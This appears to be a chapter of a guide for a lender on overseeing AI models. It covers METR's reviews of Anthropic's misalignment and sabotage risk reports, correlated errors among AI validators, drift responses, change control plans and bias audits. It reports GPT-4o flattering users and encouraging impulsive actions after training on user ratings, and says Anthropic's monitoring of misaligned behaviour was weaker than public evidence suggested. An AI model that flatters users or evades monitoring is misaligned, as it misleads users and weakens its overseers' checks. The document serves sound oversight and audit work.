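An outside evaluator can sometimes examine evidence that customers never see. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for such a review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its first report on whether its models might act against their developers' intentions. It published one review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

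METR has since found faults in Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, but its summary counted one missing reply as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

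In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

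The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have overrated the monitoring, and can't check by how much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. However, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but had little chance of finding facts the report left out.

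METR later got much closer access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication under the new terms, though it can still require redactions.

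This work revealed that Anthropic's private and public accounts differed on how much AI was speeding up its research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public August report described a speedup, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

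Readers can't check most of the basis for METR's broader assessment of Anthropic's AI R&D acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR had the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether a second expert would have read it differently.

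*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that others can judge the evaluators themselves. Otherwise, a company could hire friendly reviewers without anyone noticing. Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, accepts that trade secrets make full publication impossible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish a summary or redacted version of the report and give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators. That protects secrets, but a lender would get only the public version unless its contract entitled it to more.

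An evaluator can have deep access to a model and still not be independent of its supplier. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those people. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

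METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but the objection about authority is hard to answer. A bank supervisor can order changes and return the next year without the bank's consent. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough to get a survey result corrected but not to stop a profitable release. The terms have also varied. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, the evaluators were unpaid and had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit their summary before they approved the final text.

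The lender would learn little about its loan assessments from these reviews, even if Anthropic were its supplier. METR asked whether the models might cause a catastrophe, and a model could pass that test and still routinely misread payslips. The lender's validators are the only reviewers in the table likely to test the drafts on the lender's own files.

### AI models as validators

An AI validator can read 20,000 drafts a year, which is too many for a lender's two human validators. It can also write thousands of stress cases, and it is cheap enough for the lender to repeat the tests after every update. Some suppliers use AI reviewers too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its own models. Such a reviewer can find gaps in an argument, but it may share the weaknesses the assessment is meant to uncover.

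In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three equally tempting wrong answers, independent mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them.

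Buying the validator from another supplier is therefore sensible but not enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a related bias in judge models, which gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. The lender can't assume that the same percentages apply to its drafts, because both studies used models that suppliers have since replaced, and multiple-choice tests differ from loan files.

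Shared blind spots sharply reduce the benefit of adding reviewers. Suppose three AI validators each miss 20% of the errors in the lender's drafts. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss only 0.2³ = 0.8%. Now suppose that 15% of errors are of a kind that none of them can detect, such as a misunderstanding of how self-employed people report income. Each validator must then miss about 5.9% of the remaining errors to reach the same 20% overall. All three together miss

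0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059³ ≈ 15.0%.

Of 800 errors a year, the three validators would miss about 120 instead of about 6. A fourth validator with the same blind spot would hardly help.

The lender can measure this overlap by planting errors in drafts. Suppose two validators each miss 40 of 200 planted errors. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 8 of the same errors. If they both miss the same 31, most of their failures have a common cause, and officers should read those 31 drafts to find it. The planted errors must include kinds that people discovered on their own, through customer complaints or random reading. If an AI model invents all the planted errors, it may leave out the kinds that AI validators can't detect.

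## What should happen when monitoring finds a change?

A lender should decide in advance who responds to an alarm, what they may do and who decides that the problem is over, because an accurate alarm does not ensure that anyone corrects the error. At JPMorgan, for example, managers responded to accurate alarms by raising the limits.

Suppose the lender's officers grade 400 of the language model's drafts each month. Over the past year they found serious errors in 4% of them. In May they find serious errors in 28 drafts, or 7%.

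### From an alarm to a limit on use

The lender first checks whether the alarm is real. If the true rate were still 4%, chance would produce 28 or more errors in only about one month in 300, but a lender that watches 30 such measures would get a chance alarm this strong about once a year. The validator looks for simple explanations, such as duplicated files or a new officer who grades more strictly, and then has officers grade another 400 drafts. They find 30 errors, so the lender treats the alarm as real.

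To find the cause, the lender reruns its 40 old test files and sorts the errors by kind of applicant.

| Cause | Answers on the old files | Errors in current drafts | Response that usually fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Unchanged and still right | Same rate for each kind of applicant, but more applicants of a difficult kind | Officers write the difficult assessments themselves |
| Concept shift | Unchanged, but some are now wrong | Higher wherever the right answer has changed | New instructions, recalibration or retraining |
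| Model change | Different | Higher, often for many kinds of applicant | Rollback |

If the model's answers on the old files differ, the lender should check its own log of changes before it blames the supplier. A broken data feed can look like an input shift, and the lender should then repair the feed rather than change the model.

How much the lender should limit the model's use depends on how much harm the errors do. The lender produces about 400 drafts a week, so an error rate of 7.5% means 30 bad drafts. Suppose officers catch half of them, and a second officer reading every draft would catch half of the remaining 15. If a bad draft that reaches a decision does $1,400 of harm on average, the second reading prevents about $10,500 of harm a week. At 15 minutes per draft and $60 an hour, the second reading costs $6,000 a week. At the normal error rate of 4%, it would prevent only $5,600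 of harm, so it is worth paying for only while the problem lasts. The $1,400 should include harm to applicants whom the lender wrongly refuses, which won't appear in its accounts.

When the harm is severe, the lender should restrict the tool before looking for the cause. For example, if a draft contains another applicant's criminal record, the lender should suspend the tool that day.

More people should be able to limit the tool's use than to restore it. Any validator or member of the risk staff could impose a limit at once. The head of consumer lending, who owns the tool, would propose a remedy, and the head of model risk would decide when full use resumes. Nobody should be able to change the threshold while the alarm is open.

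### Choosing a remedy

Rollback, a return to an earlier version, suits a model change because the lender already knows how the old version performs. It is possible only if the supplier still offers that version, and it doesn't help with concept shift, because the old version is just as out of date.

A manual adjustment is the quickest correction to a score. When self-employed borrowers turned out to default at 14% instead of 8%, the lender could have added six percentage points to every self-employed applicant's estimate within a day. This is crude because it adds the same amount for the safest and the riskiest applicants. The adjustment also needs an expiry date. Otherwise, it may still be in place after developers have corrected the model, and the lender would count the same risk twice.

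Recalibration spreads the correction more sensibly. The developers add a constant to each applicant's log-odds of default:

b = ln(0.14/0.86) − ln(0.08/0.92) ≈ 0.63

The recalibration raises an estimate of 3% to 5.5% and one of 20% to 32%. It keeps applicants within the group in the same order, so it can't help if the model now ranks them wrongly. Correcting the ranking requires retraining, which needs far more recent outcomes than estimating a single constant does. The lender should withdraw the model if no remedy passes its tests, or if it can't contain the harm in the meantime.

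The lender should choose the test for restoring full use before it sees the results. For example, it could end the second reading if officers find at most 22 serious errors in 400 new drafts. A system whose serious error rate is back at 4% would pass about 94% of the time, and one still at 7.5% would pass about 7% of the time.

### When retraining makes things worse

A lender could skip most of these steps by automatically retraining and releasing the model whenever new data arrive. This is fast, and it works well when the newest data are the best guide to the future.

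Recent data are a poor guide after a temporary shock. Suppose 4% of borrowers normally default, but a payment holiday holds the recorded rate at 1% for six months. A model retrained on the latest twelve months, half of them normal, learns an average rate of 2.5%. When the holiday ends, its forecasts are more than a third too low, just as the postponed payments fall due. A person who knows about the holiday can leave those months out, but software that has only the loan records can't distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one.

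Retraining can also lock in the model's own mistakes. Suppose a lender serves self-employed people in 20 trades, all with a true default rate of 8%. Each year it retrains on the latest 50 loans in each trade and refuses any trade whose measured rate is above 12%. A trade has about a 10% chance each year of exceeding that limit through bad luck. The lender then stops lending to it and collects no new outcomes that could correct the estimate. After five years it would have shut out about eight of the 20 trades, even though none was unusually risky. If the model instead underestimates a trade's risk, the lender keeps lending to that trade and can correct the estimate when it sees the defaults.

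OpenAI had trouble with a different kind of feedback, its users' approval. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People reviewed the update and chose to release it, so the retraining was not automatic.

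Some expert testers had warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI relied on those results over the concerns of the testers, who had expertise but lacked what banks would call standing. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the trial was poorly suited to catching it because flattery tends to raise the approval that the trial measured.

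OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good.

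### Releasing a new version in steps

A fixed model version lets the lender choose when to switch to a new one. Before switching, it can run both models on every file while showing officers only the old model's drafts. An input shift then can't explain a difference between the models, and errors in the new drafts harm nobody. This parallel run doesn't show how officers will react to the new drafts. More fluent writing, for instance, might make them check less carefully.

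Releasing the new model for a small, random share of files does test this, but at a 5% share the lender would get only 20 new drafts a week and need 20 weeks to collect 400. A supplier with millions of users can collect that many almost immediately, so small releases suit suppliers better.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows that faults can still go unnoticed in small releases. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing. In late August, a configuration mistake occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Around the same time, engineers removed an old workaround, thinking they had fixed its cause, and exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded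 the most probable next token. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which peaked at 16%.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the bad answers. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Comparing a dated log of changes with a chart of complaints might have revealed the link sooner.

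Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and reversed the other two changes between 2 and 12 September. It also rolled back the compiler change for Sonnet 4, although engineers could not reproduce the bug there. This is sensible when a rollback has few drawbacks. Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), linked to the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

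A similar problem followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers, but users preferred quality, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once after an idle hour. A bug cleared it at every turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
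- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

Users' complaints were again the main signal, and they again looked like normal variation at first. The changes affected different users at different times, and two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the tool's hidden instructions. It has also promised waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality.

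None of the three changes affected the interface other companies use to call the model. A customer running one-token tests on that interface would have found nothing while the coding tool got worse. The lender should therefore run its 40 old files through the whole system officers use, including the instructions and the search tool.

The suppliers wrote these accounts themselves. They are candid about missed warnings, but the accounts don't measure the harm to users and omit any faults that a supplier never noticed or never published.

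### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US manufacturers generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they significantly change a medical device. Applying for every retraining would delay improvements, but unlimited retraining would make the original approval meaningless. As a compromise, a manufacturer can describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed this approach in 2019, and a 2022 law authorised it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

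The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- The description of modifications lists a small number of specific changes, such as retraining on more data from the same kind of patient. It also gives their expected frequency, and whether people or software will install them.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each change. It sets the pass marks and says what triggers retraining, such as drift in the data.
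- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The test data must stay hidden from the people developing the model. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for rolling back a released update.

The manufacturer compares each new version with both the latest version and the original. The comparison with the original catches small losses that add up over several updates. If each update were compared only with the version before it and could be up to five percentage points worse, three updates could each lose four points and pass, leaving the device 12 points worse than the one the FDA approved.

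The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where a plan ends.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | A claim that the retrained model can also predict instability in advance |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
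| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

In the ventilator example, the FDA had approved the change but not the new way of measuring its success. The lender would deviate in a similar way if it replaced its judge model halfway through a test.

The guidance is not binding, but departing from an approved plan generally makes the device illegal to sell. That is a much stronger consequence than a US bank faces for ignoring the 2026 guidance on model risk.

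One update made under such a plan is Fibresolve 2, which reads chest scans for signs of a lung-scarring disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by the manufacturer, compared it with the approved version on the same 300 patients. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the old model when such data are missing. It detected 44.6% of cases, while the old version detected 41.0%. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 percentage points, and the 95% range for the difference ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The update therefore passed, although the study did not show that it was better than the old version.

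That margin is generous, since a true fall from 41% to 32% would have counted as acceptable. The test is good evidence that the model change did no great harm on the cases tested, but the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so it can't show how well either version works on today's patients and scanners.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, as reported by Eglovitch, 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers did not identify the barriers. One may be that manufacturers can't foresee their most useful changes in enough detail. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines at the first assessment, but it does not specify how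 detailed the definition must be (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*).

The lender could write such a plan for its scoring model. It might approve in advance any yearly recalibration with a constant b between −0.3 and 0.3, provided the recalibrated model passes a test on newer loans. The correction of 0.63 for self-employed borrowers would fall outside that range and need a full validation. The lender can't list the language model's changes in advance because the supplier chooses them. It can only set the tests that a new version must pass, and those tests protect the lender only if its contract lets it keep using the old version until they are finished.

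## What does an audit certificate show, and how long does it stay true?

A lender that can't inspect its supplier's model may ask the supplier for an audit certificate instead. A certificate covers only what the assessor checked, as it was on the date of the check. People use the term "audit certificate" for several different documents, and a lender that confuses them may think it has evidence about its loan assessments when it has none.

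### Four instruments

| Instrument | What the assessor examines | Criteria | Assessor | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages its AI work | The standard's requirements for policies, risk assessment, monitoring and correction | A certification body | Normally three years, with yearly check-ups |
| EU AI Act certificate | A high-risk AI system's documentation and its provider's quality management | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | A notified body, which a national authority has designated | At most four or five years, depending on the system |
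| ISAE 3000 report | A claim that the parties define | Criteria that the parties choose or a law supplies | Usually an accounting firm | No expiry date, but it covers a stated date or past period |
| New York City bias audit | A tool for hiring or promotion | A set calculation, with no pass mark | An independent auditor | One year |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. Auditors check, for example, whether an organisation makes someone responsible for each system, assesses the risks and corrects faults. A supplier could be certified and still sell a model that misreads one payslip in ten, as long as the supplier has a working process for finding and correcting such errors. The certificate has a stated scope, which may leave out the product the lender uses. If the product is covered, the certificate is some evidence that a complaint about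 payslips would reach a person whose job is to deal with it.

The EU's AI Act works more like product safety law. A provider must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets requirements in areas such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use. If the lender made loans in the EU, it would be the provider of its scoring model, because it built the model for its own use. It would probably also be the provider of the drafting tool, because it turned a general-purpose model into a system for assessing borrowers.

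Neither system would need an outside certificate. Under Article 43 of the Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system does the assessment itself. Notified bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems, and products such as medical devices for which other EU laws already require an outside assessor. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that this reliance on other laws produces risk classes that don't adequately reflect AI-specific risks. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The provider can have it extended after a re-assessment.

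A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment sooner. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition: a change to the system that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A yearly recalibration that the lender planned from the start would not count. An unplanned supplier update that made the drafts too inaccurate to comply would count, although the lender might not notice it. The definition covers only changes to the system, so a doubling of self-employed applicants would not count, however many errors it caused. Under the Act, the provider's duty to monitor the system in use covers such shifts.

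These requirements do not bind the lender yet, because amendments postponed them. The amendments were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Shumaker's *Client Alert* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses with the earlier date.

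ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, is the most flexible of the four instruments. An accounting firm could report, for example, on the lender's claim that serious errors occurred in fewer than 5% of drafts between January and June. In a reasonable-assurance report, the firm concludes that the claim is correct in all material respects. A limited-assurance report involves less testing, and the firm concludes only that it noticed nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

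The value of such a report depends heavily on its criteria. If the lender defined a serious error so narrowly that an omitted debt did not count, the firm could truthfully confirm a low error rate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how to develop criteria for New York City's bias audits from the text of the law and from experience testing systems for bias and assessing their risks. It argues that a purely mathematical view of bias is not enough to capture the effects of a biased system or prevent discrimination.

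### How New York City's bias audits have worked

New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on what happens when a law requires AI audits. DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

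The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with a ratio of 0.3. The auditor publishes a measurement but doesn't certify that the tool met a standard.

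Few employers published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A missing report did not prove a violation, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The paper's title refers to this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell how many employers are breaking the law.

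Favourable results are probably overrepresented among published audits. Only 9 of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market have lower ratios. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and one employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected candidate sue. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, which may be cheaper than losing a discrimination case.

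In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, all they could find by early November 2024. The results were less favourable, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits, which helps explain the difference from the smaller collection.

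The data behind the audits were often weak. An employer can pool its records with those of other employers that use the same tool, so its published audit may include little or none of its own data. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records from real use. In one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't show anything about how the tool treats people.

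Missing information about applicants also made many of the ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those applicants out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45/150 = 30% and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that such assumptions are extreme. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

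The yearly renewal also failed as a check for change. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13. Some of the new reports had later dates but appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. The reports also lacked version numbers, so when a ratio changed, readers could not tell whether the tool, the applicants or the choice of data had changed.

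Enforcement was weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state. City officials had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

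An accurate audit can still be too narrow. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, which was not subject to the New York law. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those whom employers hired. The difference was not statistically significant, so an audit of the overall result would have found no problem. When the researchers followed candidates through each stage, they found five gender disparities. The impact ratio was 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. The disparities arose from the combination of available vacancies, the keywords staff chose, automatic filtering and the choices of staff and employers. If the lender audited only its scoring model, it could miss disparities in a similar way, because officers also read the language model's drafts and can override the score.

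Local Law 144 has had some benefit, because it made dozens of audits public and so let researchers find their faults. But *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Many of the law's failures come from choices the city could have made differently, such as letting employers decide whether the law applies to them. The lack of version numbers and the reuse of old data are more general problems that would weaken any certificate that relies on yearly renewal.

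### How far a tested failure rate can move

Even a careful test becomes less informative once the cases change, but a simple limit applies to how much. Suppose an assessor tests the lender's language model on 3,000 randomly chosen files and finds no serious failures. By the rule of three, the serious failure rate is at most about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The lender wants to know how high that rate could be some months later.

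Start with the case in which neither the model nor the right answers have changed. Each kind of file x then has the same probability of failure r(x) as before, and only its share of the files has changed, from P_0(x) to P_t(x). The change in the overall failure rate is

R_t − R_0 = Σ_x [P_t(x) − P_0(x)] · r(x).

Since r(x) is between 0 and 1, the increase is largest when the model always fails on the files that have become more common and never fails on those that have become rarer. In that worst case, the increase equals the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in share:

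D = ½ Σ_x |P_t(x) − P_0(x)|

The current failure rate can therefore be no higher than

R_t ≤ R_0 + D.

If D is 2%, the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. This would happen if 2% of the files were now a kind of bookkeeping export the assessor had never seen, and the model misread every one. Running 30,000 clean tests before release instead of 3,000 would only lower the limit to 2.01%.

If the model has changed too, the lender must add M, the share of current files on which the new version behaves differently from the old one. The new model can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two differ. If the model's answers vary at random, M is the average distance between the old and new distributions of answers to the same file. Concept shift adds a similar term, C, the share of current files whose right answer has changed:

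R_t ≤ R_0 + D + M + C

Suppose D is 2%, the supplier's update changes the recommendation on 5% of files, and the lender's new cap on debt payments changes the right answer for 3%. The upper limit on the error rate is then 10.1%, about a hundred times the original limit. The true error rate may be much lower, because some of the changed recommendations may be improvements, but the lender can't tell that from the old certificate.

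M is easier to measure than D. The lender can run the old and new versions on a sample of current files, provided the supplier still offers both. To measure D exactly, the lender would need to know the frequency of every possible file, which is impossible for long documents that are nearly all unique. Grouping the files gives only a minimum value for D. In the earlier example with four score bins, D was at least 8%, so the certificate's 0.1% limit on the failure rate would rise to at least 8.1%. The population stability index in that example was 0.033, which counts as stable, but the index was not designed to check a limit that low.

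The limit can be much tighter if the assessor reports results separately for each kind of case. Suppose the 3,000 clean tests included 2,400 salaried and 600 self-employed applicants, and the share of self-employed applicants then doubles from 20% to 40%. D is 20%, so the general formula gives a nearly useless limit of 20.1%. But the assessor can give separate limits of about 0.15% for salaried and 0.61% for self-employed applicants, with 95% confidence that both hold. For the new mix, the limit is

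0.60 × 0.15% + 0.40 × 0.61% ≈ 0.34%.

This assumes that the files within each group are still like those in the test. A certificate that gives only one overall figure omits the information about each group.

The formula also suggests that an expiry date should depend on how fast the inputs move and what failure rate the lender can tolerate. If the inputs move by up to 0.5% a month, D is at most 6% after a year. A lender that can tolerate a failure rate of 3% would therefore lose its guarantee after about six months, even with the same model and the same policy. In a stable year, the guarantee could last much longer. A lender can't do this calculation for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the assessor does not measure a failure rate.

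Bias audits are similarly sensitive to small shifts. Suppose a tool selects 34% of women and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.85. If the applicants in each group shift by 2%, the selection rates could become 32% and 42%, and the ratio would fall to 0.76. The published audit would still show 0.85 until the employer replaced it.

### The same audit a year later

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how the results of a bias audit of language models change over time. Each model acted as a venture capitalist, reading a short pitch for a language-learning tool and deciding whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a man or a woman from one of six ethnic or national groups. The universities were either elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Each model saw each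 of the 216 combinations 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. Most of these were in October, when six models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic each assessed six pitches.

A year after the first audit, only one of its four models was still available under its original identifier for a second audit. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, the platform that ran the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. The remaining model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which Facchini called under a dated name meant to identify a fixed version. The prompts were byte-for-byte identical, so D was zero and a change in the inputs could not explain any difference between the audits.

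The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on the amount GPT-4.1 invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university, compared with a less prestigious one | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman, compared with a man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
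| French name, compared with a White American one | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with a US one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with a US one | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The premium for an elite education fell by about a fifth, from roughly €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. The premium for French names disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects in the audit showed that the pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

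The evidence about any single effect is weaker. If each call is treated as independent, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant even after a correction for testing nine effects (p = 0.029). But the audit used only 36 founder names, each in 150 calls per run, and a model may respond unusually to a particular name. When Facchini treated names, rather than calls, as independent, p rose to 0.084, or 0.585 after the correction. None of the nine effects passed this stricter test. The study is therefore good evidence that the old audit no longer described the model, but it can't establish which biases changed.

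The October run gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The elite premium moved by only 0.01 in those five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year. The effect of being a woman moved about as much in five weeks as in a year, so its yearly change may be just random variation. One repeat for each model is too few to estimate that variation reliably.

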